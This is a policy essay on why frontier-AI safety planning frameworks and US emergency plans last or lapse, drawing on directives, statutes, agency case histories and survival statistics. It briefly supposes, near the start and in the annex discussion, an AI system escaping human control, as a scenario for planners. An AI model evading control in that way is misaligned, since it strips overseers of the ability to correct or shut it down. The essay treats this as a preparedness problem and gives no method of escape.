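# How Safety Planning Frameworks for Frontier AI Are Made to Last, and Why They Lapse

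## What these frameworks are and how they end

A planning framework is a standing agreement on who does what, in what order and with what resources, when a foreseen danger arises. Governments have long had such agreements for epidemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. In the past few years, officials and companies have started to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined three of the dangers: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights (the learned numbers it runs on), or a user gets around a public model's safeguards to build a biological weapon. They urged the US government to write formal plans for specific scenarios like these and to decide which agency would do what. The National Preparedness Report, a federal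 review of readiness for disasters, did not cover AI risk.

Two kinds of framework are relevant here. The first, a cross-agency framework, binds or guides several government bodies, none of which commands the others. One example is the arrangement around the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress established in 2022. The Biden White House described the office's job as advising the President and coordinating agencies before and during a biological threat. The departments that would do most of the work in an epidemic remain under the authority of their own heads.

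A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. In Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they promised to manage risks effectively, to hold themselves accountable for developing their systems safely, and to be transparent to outsiders, including governments. Each firm gives the details in its company safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

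Both families exist because no participant can order the others to comply. Inside government, *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes how some presidential orders begin "bottom up": an agency wants the whole executive branch to follow a policy but "lacks the authority to bind other agencies itself", so its officials draft an order for the President to sign. The President can command all the agencies, but he is usually not directly involved, even while they argue over the wording. After he signs, day-to-day cooperation depends largely on officials who answer to different superiors.

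Companies have no common superior, so one developer cannot make a rival keep a promise. According to CSET, a firm may release a model that crosses its own risk threshold because a competitor, perhaps in China, may release a similar one anyway. A plan also needs both the companies' knowledge of what their models can do and the government's classified intelligence and weapons expertise. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, which neither side could do alone.

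### Orders, directives, statutes and appropriations

How a framework ends in the United States depends a good deal on which of several kinds of legal instrument it rests on. One kind, the executive order, is a written instruction from the President, usually to executive branch officials on how to run their agencies. According to *Presidential Directives* (2019), a Congressional Research Service briefing, executive orders generally have no end date and stay in force when presidents change, but any later President may amend or revoke them.

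The term "presidential directive" can cover every instruction of this sort, but in emergency planning it usually means a national security directive, which is often classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) cites a 2000 Justice Department opinion that found no substantive difference in legal effect between executive orders and directives. The practical difference is that executive orders appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while directives stay in the files of the National Security Council staff.

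A statute is a law that Congress passes and the President signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. A legal mandate is a duty that a statute places on a body, and a President cannot cancel it by order. Some statutes contain a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Congress normally creates an agency or programme through one law, an authorization, and funds it through another, an appropriation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* explains. The Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation, so Congress can create an office and then leave it with no money to spend.

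### Six endings and their tests

A framework is adopted when someone with authority formally approves it and the bodies it names start to use it. It can fail at either step, and it can end in several ways after adoption. Each of these outcomes leaves evidence that an outsider can look for.

| Ending | What happens | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopted | A draft or bill exists, but nobody with authority approves it | No signature, enactment or recorded approval |
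| Adopted but unused | Approval is on record, but the named bodies do not act on it | No plan, rehearsal or response under it |
| Superseded | A later framework replaces it on the same ground | A later text that takes over its functions |
| Revoked | Someone with authority formally cancels it | A dated cancelling document |
| Lapsed | A deadline passes without renewal | An expiry date in the past and no renewing law |
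| Unstaffed mandate | The duty or office still exists in law, without people or money | No staff in post, or no funds, while the statute stands |

The FRONTIER Act may turn out to be a case of non-adoption. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), reads the bill as requiring incident reports and independent audits, and as letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by the start of December Trahan was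 reworking the text and might proceed without Obernolte. This version will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

Disuse is harder to see. The Obama administration left its successors a guide to the first response to dangerous infectious diseases, known as the pandemic playbook. Officials briefed the Trump administration on it during the new President's first year. Politico reported that the playbook was then "thrown onto a shelf", an account repeated in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*. The example is imperfect, because a guide does not oblige a successor to do anything, and one could equally say that the new administration never adopted it. Either way, the evidence to look for is later plans, rehearsals or decisions that cite the document.

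Supersession is better documented. In January 2026 the Attorney General announced an Artificial Intelligence Task Force at the Justice Department. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that a departmental memorandum of 13 October set up a task force with a wider remit and folded the earlier one's work into it. The memorandum names the earlier task force, which makes the test easy to apply.

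The National Archives and the Federal Register keep public tables that show whether a later order has revoked, amended or superseded an executive order. President Biden's 2023 AI order told agencies to develop tests of model capabilities, examine threats to critical infrastructure and work with industry on voluntary safety standards. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A classified directive, however, may stay secret for decades, and outsiders may not learn that it existed, let alone that someone cancelled it.

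Lapse is mainly a risk for statutes, since executive orders seldom have end dates. A statute's provisions can lapse at different times. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, for example, authorizes a set of emergency programmes in the federal health department. Many of its provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several of them only until 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025).

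The effect of a lapse also depends on what has expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* explains that an agency's statutory duties continue if only the authorization of funds runs out, or if Congress provides too little money without forbidding the activity. An agency can therefore have a legal mandate but no staff to carry it out.

The pandemic office shows such a gap forming and then partly filling again. The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. The second Trump administration inherited six, and all of them had left by the end of June 2025, Think Global Health reports, although the law still required the office. In February, several outlets had wrongly named the biosecurity expert Gerry Parker as its director, but he had taken a post at the National Security Council.

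By August 2026, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed Sara Brenner as director. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* counted one health official and a second biosecurity specialist on the revived staff. The office no longer meets the strict test of having nobody in post, but it once had 15 people, and its mandate should count as staffed only if two can carry out its duties.

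These cases suggest that legal records alone may not show whether a framework is still in use. Someone who checked only the legal databases in autumn 2025 would have found the pandemic office in good standing. Disuse and missing staff show up in rosters, budgets and the dates on subordinate plans, so those are the records to ask for.

No official table lists company promises, and a company can withdraw one by publishing a new version of its policy that leaves it out. To check which promises still stand, an outsider can compare dated versions line by line and ask whether anyone at the company is still responsible for carrying out what remains.

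### Lasting is not the same as working

Durability is how long a framework stays in force and in use. One way to measure it is the hazard rate, the chance that a framework still active at the start of a year ends during that year. At a steady hazard rate of 20 per cent, about half of frameworks would remain after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) and about a tenth after ten. The rate measures only survival, not whether a plan would work, since ineffective plans can last and effective ones can lapse.

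Executive Order 11030 has lasted since President Kennedy issued it in 1962. It sets out how executive orders are prepared. A draft goes to the budget office, then to the Attorney General, who checks its form and legality, then to the Federal Register's office, which checks for errors, and then back to the President. Later presidents amended the order in small ways, such as correcting the budget office's name in 1987 and changing "typewritten" to "prepared" in 2006. But the order attaches no consequence to skipping the procedure, and Richards notes that presidents have issued significant orders without it. He cites a *New York Times* report that President Trump signed his first order suspending travel from certain countries "with little or no legal review."

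The 1962 order is an office procedure rather than an emergency plan, so the comparison is limited. It is still in use, and Richards finds evidence that agencies regularly consult one another on drafts, commonly through three rounds of comments. But a scholar he cites suggests that the White House may depart from the procedure when a subject is politically sensitive or officials fear leaks, that is, when the stakes are high. An emergency plan with the same weakness could work for decades on routine business, with its department names kept up to date, and still fail the first time it was needed in an emergency.

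The opposite case is a plan that ends early for a good reason. Suppose an exercise (a rehearsal of a plan against an invented emergency) shows that two departments each expect the other to take charge. They replace the plan in its second year with one that names a lead agency, the body responsible for starting and coordinating a joint response. Judged only by how long it lasted, the first plan did badly, but replacing it made everyone who relies on the arrangement safer.

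The 2006 pandemic preparedness law comes fairly close to this in practice. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time making changes in response to earlier public health emergencies. The original text lasted seven years before its first revision, but the system it set up stayed in place. Anyone measuring durability therefore has to decide whether to measure how long the text lasts or how long the system lasts, and the system is usually what matters to the public.

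A replacement isn't necessarily an improvement, either. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, and on 14 May 2026 its governor signed a replacement built around notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the AI company xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC wanted a stronger law, so it is not a neutral judge. But its objection is about what the two laws contain, and only comparing their contents can settle whether the new one is better.

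### The frameworks in force in December 2026

Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law in early December, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on the debate. An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Six companies made promises about controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as not legally enforceable. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy, and the Justice Department's task force is its contact point within the department. The companies also have their Seoul commitments of 2024 and their own safety frameworks. State laws require transparency plans, reports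 of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models.

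## Getting a planning system adopted

Most of the frameworks in force at the end of 2026 have at least been signed or publicly announced. For a planning system, a common method by which agencies write their emergency plans, that is about halfway to adoption. Someone drafts the system, other agencies clear the text, and the President or a department head signs it. A lead department must then write guidance, each agency must find and train planners, and the planners must finish some plans. If the process stops at the signature, the system exists in law but nobody can use it in an emergency.

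### Six steps and who can stop them

| Step | What has to happen | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | White House staff or one agency write a text | The office that owns the draft, by never finishing it |
| Clearance | Other agencies comment and agree | Any agency with a large stake, by objecting or by sending people who cannot decide |
| Signature | The President or a department head approves | The signer, and the aides who control what reaches the signer |
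| Guidance | The lead department explains how to write a plan | The lead department, through delay |
| Trained planners | Agencies assign staff and train them | Agency heads, and the legislators who fund them |
| First plans | Agencies write plans and start to use them | Every agency, by doing nothing |

Clearance can take a long time. *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* (Mayer and Carafano, 2007) describes clearance at the Homeland Security Council, the White House body that then coordinated policy on domestic emergencies. The officials agencies sent to its coordinating committee often lacked the authority to make decisions for their departments. One participant described the meetings as "one step forward, two steps back" affairs. Mayer and Carafano wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Mayer had held senior posts in the Department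 of Homeland Security, so this is partly the view of the department that wanted the others to agree.

Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8* (2011), disagreements that agencies cannot settle go through the homeland security adviser to the President, who can break the deadlock. But someone has to be willing to take the disagreement to him, and a dispute over planning methods may not seem worth his time.

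Agencies may also win exemptions during clearance. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 8 (HSPD-8), the text of which is in the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Directive 8* (2003), requires DHS to inventory federal response assets and record how ready each one is. The Defense Department only has to describe which of its organizations could help, and the directive leaves the Defense Secretary's authority over planning and exercises untouched. PPD-8 has a similar exemption for Defense and adds one for the Attorney General and the director of the FBI. Neither text shows who asked for these clauses. An agency that obtains an exemption has less reason to object to the draft, but also less of a duty to take part later. An AI emergency plan would probably depend on these same departments.

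Even after a planning system has been signed, an agency can stop it without raising an objection. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *The Federal Preparedness Report* (2009), about 68 per cent of federal departments and agencies had not reported whether they complied with the National Incident Management System, a standard procedure for running a joint response. Reporting was voluntary for them, and DHS had no power to compel important data from other agencies. Among states and territories, over 96 per cent reported that they had put the procedure in place, about one in seven of them with a plan to correct remaining faults.

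The states had a financial reason to comply, because adopting the procedure was a condition of some federal grants. The DHS grant money that states and cities put into this work rose from $5 million in 2004 to $282 million in 2007. Compliance was self-assessed, and an agency that did not report may still have complied. Even so, the contrast between the states and the federal agencies suggests that a directive alone gives the lead department little power over other agencies.

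### The Integrated Planning System

President George W. Bush signed HSPD-8 in December 2003. It required a national preparedness goal, an exercise programme and annual status reports, but it gave agencies no common method for writing plans. In July 2005 DHS released fifteen scenarios of terrorist attacks and natural disasters for planners to use in working out what people and equipment the country would need.

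The department's earlier attempt at a common method was the National Planning and Execution System. Its name resembles that of the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System, which the armed forces used to turn political decisions into detailed military plans. Little public information about the department's system remains. A Wikipedia entry, *Integrated Planning System*, says the later system replaced it and relies on coordination rather than command and control. An encyclopedia entry is weak evidence, but a Government Technology columnist who skimmed the new document noticed the same emphasis in *NEW*, and approved of it because few means of control were available anyway.

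On 4 December 2007, Bush issued Annex I to HSPD-8, which ordered the government to build the new system and establish consistent planning within and among all levels of government. The White House official Joel Bagnal predicted a significant improvement "if properly implemented", according to EMS1's *Annex to Homeland Security Establishes U.S. National Planning System*.

DHS released the Integrated Planning System (IPS) thirteen months later, in January 2009. It applied to federal agencies with a role in homeland security and was meant for planning against the fifteen scenarios. The Federal Preparedness Report is dated 13 January, a week before President Obama took office. It lists the creation of the IPS among the department's accomplishments, but also says DHS was still leading an effort at "developing and institutionalizing" it. So the work of getting agencies to use the IPS had barely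 begun when the people who had ordered it left office.

It is unclear how many plans agencies finished under the IPS, and there appears to be no public list. The summary of the 2009 report credits DHS and its partners with plans for 18 infrastructure sectors and with joint work on hurricane evacuation along the Gulf Coast, but it does not attribute either to the IPS. PPD-8 later kept in force any individual plans that agencies had made under HSPD-8 and Annex I, which suggests that some existed, although the clause may have been only a precaution. Some of the plans may also have been classified. The public record shows that the IPS reached the guidance step, but not whether it got further.

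### What its replacement kept

President Obama signed PPD-8 on 30 March 2011, a little over two years after the release of the IPS. The directive rescinded HSPD-8 and Annex I, apart from one paragraph of the annex.

Critics and analysts disagreed about how much this threw away. Mayer and McNeill (2011), in *Two Steps Backward*, complained that the directive "reads as though the past seven years never happened." The directive mentions none of the lists of tasks and capabilities that DHS had drawn up with state and local officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, written six months later, treats the new policy as an evolution of the old one. Both directives start from capabilities, the things a country must be able to do in many kinds of disaster, such as search and rescue. Both also served a 2006 law, passed after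 Hurricane Katrina, that requires a national preparedness goal and system whoever is President.

The fifteen scenarios lost their central place. Under HSPD-8, planners had used them to derive the list of capabilities. Under PPD-8, officials relied more on a national risk assessment, whose full results are classified, and possibly on a single extreme "meta-scenario", a disaster without warning that strikes an area of seven million people and kills 195,000 in the first hours. The list of capabilities also changed, from five common capabilities and 29 others to 32 in all. FEMA, the federal emergency management agency, indicated that it would publish a "cross-walk" matching the two lists, but it had not done so by October 2011. The lack of a cross-walk would have mattered more than the change of directive to a state planner who had organized years of work around the old list.

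Much survived, including individual plans and the National Response Framework of January 2008, which sets out how agencies respond together to a disaster. The exercise programme also continued, though it was unclear how PPD-8 might revise it. FEMA later issued new planning guidance, the *National Planning System* (2015), which divides plans into strategic, operational and tactical levels. The department had already used those terms in 2009.

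The changeover did leave a gap, because the new interagency operational plans were not due until September 2012, eighteen months after the President had rescinded the old method. Mayer and McNeill were right that the directive ignored earlier work by name, but the Congressional Research Service's comparison better describes what happened. Much of the wider preparedness system continued after the text of the IPS was withdrawn.

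### The same problem overseas

American agencies had meanwhile gone through a similar sequence with plans for foreign crises. President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 56 in May 1997, after difficult interventions in Somalia and Haiti. For each large operation that involved both soldiers and civilians, the directive called for an executive committee of the participating agencies and a joint political-military plan. The agencies were to rehearse the plan and review the results. Officials used the method unevenly, though they did use it for Kosovo.

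In 2001 the new Bush administration reorganized the committees the directive relied on, and White House staff drafted a successor that the President never signed. Because the administration had already set the old directive aside, the United States went into Afghanistan and Iraq without one in effect.

Bush signed National Security Presidential Directive 44 in December 2005. It superseded Directive 56 and put the Secretary of State in charge of coordinating the reconstruction and stabilization of countries at risk of conflict or recovering from it. In 2007, senior officials approved the Interagency Management System to carry out the directive. It had a policy group in Washington, a planning cell to join the relevant military headquarters, and a team of civilians to deploy to the affected country. Agencies rehearsed it, but no administration activated the whole system for a real crisis. The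 State Department decided in 2010 to replace it.

The President signed two of these four instruments, Directives 56 and 44, and senior officials approved the Interagency Management System. Directive 56 has the clearest record of use. Directive 44 produced an office and much planning work, while the management system, the most elaborate of the four in design, never became fully operational.

### A cyber plan with no final version

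The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which describes how federal agencies, states and companies should respond together to a serious cyberattack, took years to adopt. Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan* reports that a first draft entered interagency review in 2009. DHS finished the plan only after President Obama ordered a review and update in July 2016, late in his second term.

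The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for an update to the plan, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS responsible for it, consulted widely. According to CISA's *New and Noteworthy* (2024), 60 organizations sat on the core planning team, and officials held more than 152 further meetings with outsiders from September 2023. CISA meant to revise the plan every two years after that.

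CISA published its draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) on 16 December, five weeks before the change of administration. The draft was labeled "pre-decisional", which means that no agency had yet committed to the text. It still had to go through federal approval, where a department can insist on changes or not reply.

There is no sign so far that the update has been adopted. In August 2025, CISA's page for the plan, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, offered only the draft and the 2016 text. No final version seems to have appeared by December 2026, by which time the first two-yearly revision would have been due, and no public explanation has come to light. CISA still has a legal duty to keep the plan up to date, but the 2016 version apparently still applies to a serious cyberattack in late 2026.

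### Why adoption failed

Bad timing may have hurt the IPS, but timing alone doesn't decide whether a planning system is adopted and lasts. Annex I remained legally in force after the change of President, but the new officials had no stake in a system that their predecessors had published days before leaving. The 2016 cyber plan also came out at the end of an administration, yet it has outlasted three changes of President. Starting early doesn't guarantee adoption either. Officials presented the first cyber draft in 2009, at the start of Obama's first term, and it took seven years. White House staff drafted the successor to Directive 56 early in Bush's first term, but he never signed it.

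The American Interest's *Action Memorandum* (2009) bases its argument on two presidencies in which planning went well. Eisenhower and Reagan each began early in their first term, involved all the relevant departments and issued the results as classified directives. Both efforts concerned national security strategy, which is quite different from emergency planning. Both Presidents also took part personally, so it is hard to tell whether the early start helped or whether Presidents who cared about planning also began it early. An early start does at least leave time to issue guidance, train staff and write the first plans while the officials who wanted them are still in office.

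Another explanation is that DHS borrowed military methods that civilian agencies could not staff. Mayer and Carafano found that, outside the Defense Department and a few others, agencies lacked people trained in operational planning and knew too little about one another's capabilities. Agencies gave priority to pandemics and hurricanes, which the White House had stressed, and it was not apparent that all of them had put enough work into the rest of the fifteen scenarios. The criticism of military methods applies more to the older National Planning and Execution System than to the IPS, which had already moved towards coordination. The criticism about staffing applies to both, and also to the Interagency Management System, which needed civilians who could leave for a conflict zone at short notice.

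Agency resistance is harder to establish. Mayer and Carafano thought that senior leaders might avoid exercises that would expose gaps to Congress and the press, and they reported that agencies still ran their own exercises, largely outside the national programme. But from outside, it is hard to tell an agency that resists a system from one that has nobody to work on it. The Defense Department, which had plenty of planners, sent an assistant secretary who came to most of the key exercises fully prepared. This is weak evidence against resistance as the main obstacle, because Defense would have been a likely place to find institutional pride. It concerns only one official, however, and Defense also had its exemptions.

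The last possible explanation is that PPD-8 was a sensible replacement and the IPS did not fail. This explains well how the IPS legally ended, but not why no plans were visible in the two years before that, when the IPS was the government's official planning method.

The shortage of planners probably did the most damage, and the lead department's inability to compel or reward the other agencies made it worse. The late release left nobody in power with a reason to fix either problem. This judgement rests on partial evidence, and a list of plans completed under the IPS could change it. If it is right, drafters of an AI plan should count the available planners before deciding how many scenarios to cover.

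### A new AI plan or an annex to an old one

Drafters of an AI plan can write a free-standing document or add an annex to an all-hazards plan, which covers any kind of disaster. PPD-8 allows for the annex approach, describing basic plans that apply to all hazards, with annexes for requirements specific to a particular threat.

An annex needs fewer of the six steps, because the basic plan already has an approved structure and people who know it. An annex can also outlast its basic plan. When the 2008 National Response Framework replaced an older plan, the old plan's annexes for particular kinds of incident stayed in place until DHS issued new ones, according to The CIP Report's *National Plans and Strategies* (2008). The framework is a useful comparison with the IPS. DHS started the revision in September 2006, put drafts out for comment a year later and released the result in January 2008,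 a year before the administration ended. The framework also replaced a plan that agencies and states already knew.

China has taken something like the annex route. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a revised master plan for emergencies that mentions AI security. The master plan sits above more specialized national, departmental and local plans, so AI gained a place in an existing hierarchy without a new institution. Officials still need a subordinate plan that names the department in charge and specifies when it should act.

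All-hazards plans also have a gap in preventing accidents, which matters for AI. The Congressional Research Service expected PPD-8 to guide the response to technological accidents such as blackouts and oil spills, but to leave their prevention to regulators and companies. The directive's prevention framework covers only imminent terrorist threats. Wasil and colleagues examined three dangers from AI. If a terrorist uses a model to build a biological weapon, existing plans for terrorism and epidemics cover much of the necessary response. If a foreign actor steals model weights, the cyber plan applies at least in part. But no basic plan clearly covers an AI system escaping human control, where the useful time to act is before any damage occurs and the developer may be the only party able to act.

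An annex also depends on the plan above it. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that in October 2026 CISA announced a strategy to give lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which relays reports from other outlets, adds that the strategy does not identify which services will lose resources and contains little on emerging technologies such as AI. A free-standing AI plan would be safer from such a shift, and planners could fit it to the handful of companies that matter. But it would have to pass every step from drafting to first plans, as the IPS did, and the agencies may not have the planners for that.

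Cyber policy suggests a middle course. It has its own directive, PPD-41 of 2016, but the White House presented it as building on PPD-8 so that agencies could handle an incident with both digital and physical effects. For AI, the most practical choice is probably to write annexes for the biological and cyber dangers and a short separate plan for loss of control. That plan would state who calls the developer, who may ask it to shut a system down, and who decides what to do if the developer refuses. The annexes should attach to plans already in force, because an AI annex to the unfinished cyber update would have been waiting since December 2024.

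### Signs that a draft is stalling

A missed date is a weak sign by itself, because a slow draft and an abandoned one can look alike for months. *CISA plans to publish draft national incident response plan this summer* (Friedman, 2024) reported that officials had told a webinar in August 2024 to expect the cyber draft that summer. It came out in December. A few months' delay was unremarkable, but it used up most of the time the administration had left. A delay deserves more attention than its length suggests when it pushes the next decision past an election or a change of leadership. CISA (2024) first set the comment deadline at 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration, and then moved it to 14 February, which left approval of the plan entirely to people who had not commissioned it.

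A better sign is a small commitment that goes unmet. CISA had promised to summarize the public comments within 30 days of the deadline, by mid-March, but five months after that its page for the plan listed no summary. Writing one needs no agreement from other departments, so its absence points to trouble inside the lead agency, either too few people or instructions to stop. CISA has since lost roughly a third of its staff, according to an account relayed by The Vanguard USA, and its acting director took the post in February 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). An acting director can sign a plan but may be less able to win a dispute with other departments over it.

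CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents is an example of mere delay. Congress ordered the rule in 2022. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and then missed its own target of September 2026. It sent the final text to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). Outsiders can see which office has the rule and since when, but no such record exists for the cyber plan.

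Anyone following an AI plan can ask its owner which office has the text now, when another agency last commented on it, and who will sign it. After it is signed, they can ask which agencies have assigned planners and when the first plan is due. If the officials who attend the clearance meetings cannot speak for their departments, the draft is probably already in trouble, regardless of the published schedule.

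## Choosing the legal form

A draft that has cleared the other agencies still needs a legal form, which determines who can end the framework later and how much warning its users get. US officials mostly choose among six forms: executive orders, presidential directives, permanent statutes, statutes with a sunset clause, agency charters and memoranda of understanding. A department head signs an agency charter to set up a board or council and define its work. A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between agencies, or between an agency and a company, that usually creates no duty a court would enforce.

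| Form | Who can end it | How fast | What keeping it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Any President | The same day, in public | Nothing, unless the order has an end date |
| Presidential directive | Any President | The same day, possibly in secret | Nothing formal, but new staff must know it exists |
| Agency charter | The department head or the President | The same day | For most advisory committees, renewal every two years |
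| Memorandum of understanding | Usually any party | After the notice its text requires | The goodwill of every party, and renewal if it has an end date |
| Statute with a sunset clause | Congress, by doing nothing | On the set date | A new law before each deadline |
| Permanent statute | Congress, by repeal | Usually months or years | Nothing for the duty itself, but yearly funding for the people who carry it out |

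When a framework is new and popular, the last column may seem less important than it is. Without further action, an executive order or a permanent statute stays in force, while a law with a sunset clause expires. The people who wanted the framework move to other jobs or lose elections, so a form that stays in force by default has an advantage over one that needs a new vote.

The weaker forms have advantages. A President can sign an order while a bill waits in committee, and two agencies that already want to cooperate can often write a memorandum without involving the White House. A sunset clause can win over legislators who would reject a permanent law. It also makes Congress review rules that may be out of date, which matters because AI changes so fast.

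But a later president can cancel an order as quickly as an earlier one signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes a policy that three presidents in a row reversed within weeks of taking office. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009.

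### How often orders, agencies and programmes end

Political scientists often use survival analysis to study how long government instruments such as orders and agencies last. The method tracks each instrument from its creation until it ends or the study stops, and estimates how circumstances such as a hostile President change the hazard rate, which is the rate at which surviving instruments end. Instruments that outlast the study are included for the years they were observed.

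Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied the method to executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. The data support her theory that revocation depends on both an order's fixed features and later changes in the political climate. Orders are more likely to be revoked when the other party takes the White House, and when the President who signed them had a friendly Congress and so less need to compromise. The main effects weaken, however, when the analysis excludes President Reagan's 1986 mass revocation of more than 360 old orders, which the White House called obsolete or inactive.

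Most executive orders are never revoked, though the proportion depends on how one counts. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change earlier orders, finds that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 per cent, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some orders in more than one group. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* reports that later presidents reversed 508 of the 4,244 orders issued by Truman and his successors, or about 12 per cent. This count excludes presidents' reversals of their own orders, which probably explains much of the gap between the two sources.

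Agencies end more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had ended by 1997. The article gives this share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The data cover 6,550 agency-years, so about 3.8 per cent of agencies ended in an average year.

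An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies ended over half a century. Lewis points out that Kaufman left out every agency created after 1923 that disappeared before 1973. Anyone who judges the durability of frameworks only by the old ones that still exist will make the same mistake.

Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates by what factor a circumstance multiplies the hazard rate, without assuming how the rate changes as an agency ages. The hazard was about 67 per cent higher under a President from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House as when the parties shared power. It more than tripled after full control passed from one party to the other. War multiplied it by roughly two and a half, because presidents reorganize the government to fight. This is a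 problem for emergency planners, who need their arrangements to hold in wartime.

Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Lewis argues that statutory agencies last longer because ending them takes legislation and because they are better able to win support from the committees that authorize and fund them. The difference may also arise because Congress passes laws mainly for agencies that already have broad support and would have lasted longer in any form. Lewis controls for several factors, including whether an agency had its own line in the budget, but no control can fully separate the effect of a statute from the effect of that support.

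A statute also carries political risk. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), a study of federal domestic programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003, found that Congress commonly restructured or ended programmes and that their funding changed significantly after enactment. Congress was most likely to transform, end or cut a programme when its party make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had passed it. Putting a framework into law therefore moves much of the risk from presidential elections to congressional ones.

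None of these studies followed emergency plans. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies and offices too small for the government's official manual, so his sample misses many of the boards on which agencies and companies meet. He also counted an agency as ended if its name, place and function all changed, even when its staff carried on with some of the old work, so many of his terminations are closer to replacement than to abolition. Thrower's study covers only the formal cancelling of executive orders, so it counts a forgotten order as still in force, and it excludes secret presidential directives. Berry and colleagues studied programmes with budgets, and a plan may never have a budget. The studies give good reason to expect that statutes last longer and that changes of party are dangerous, but they don't provide a hazard rate for plans.

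### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an executive order has a 2 per cent chance of ending in an ordinary year and a 40 per cent chance in a year when the presidency changes party. Its chance of lasting eight years that include one such change is 0.98^7 × 0.6, or about 52 per cent. If one party held the presidency throughout, the chance would be 85 per cent.

Lewis's estimate suggests that a statute halves both inputs, to 1 per cent and 20 per cent, which raises the chance of surviving the same eight years to about 75 per cent. Strictly, the Cox model halves the hazard at each moment rather than the yearly probability, which gives a chance of the square root of 0.52, or 72 per cent. A sunset clause adds another point at which the framework can end each time it comes up for renewal.

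| Illustrative framework over eight years | Calculation | Chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, no change of party | 0.98^8 | 85% |
| Executive order, one change of party | 0.98^7 × 0.6 | 52% |
| Permanent statute, one change of party | 0.99^7 × 0.8 | 75% |
| Statute with one renewal, at 80% odds | 0.99^7 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 60% |
| Statute with two renewals, at 80% odds each | 0.99^7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 48% |

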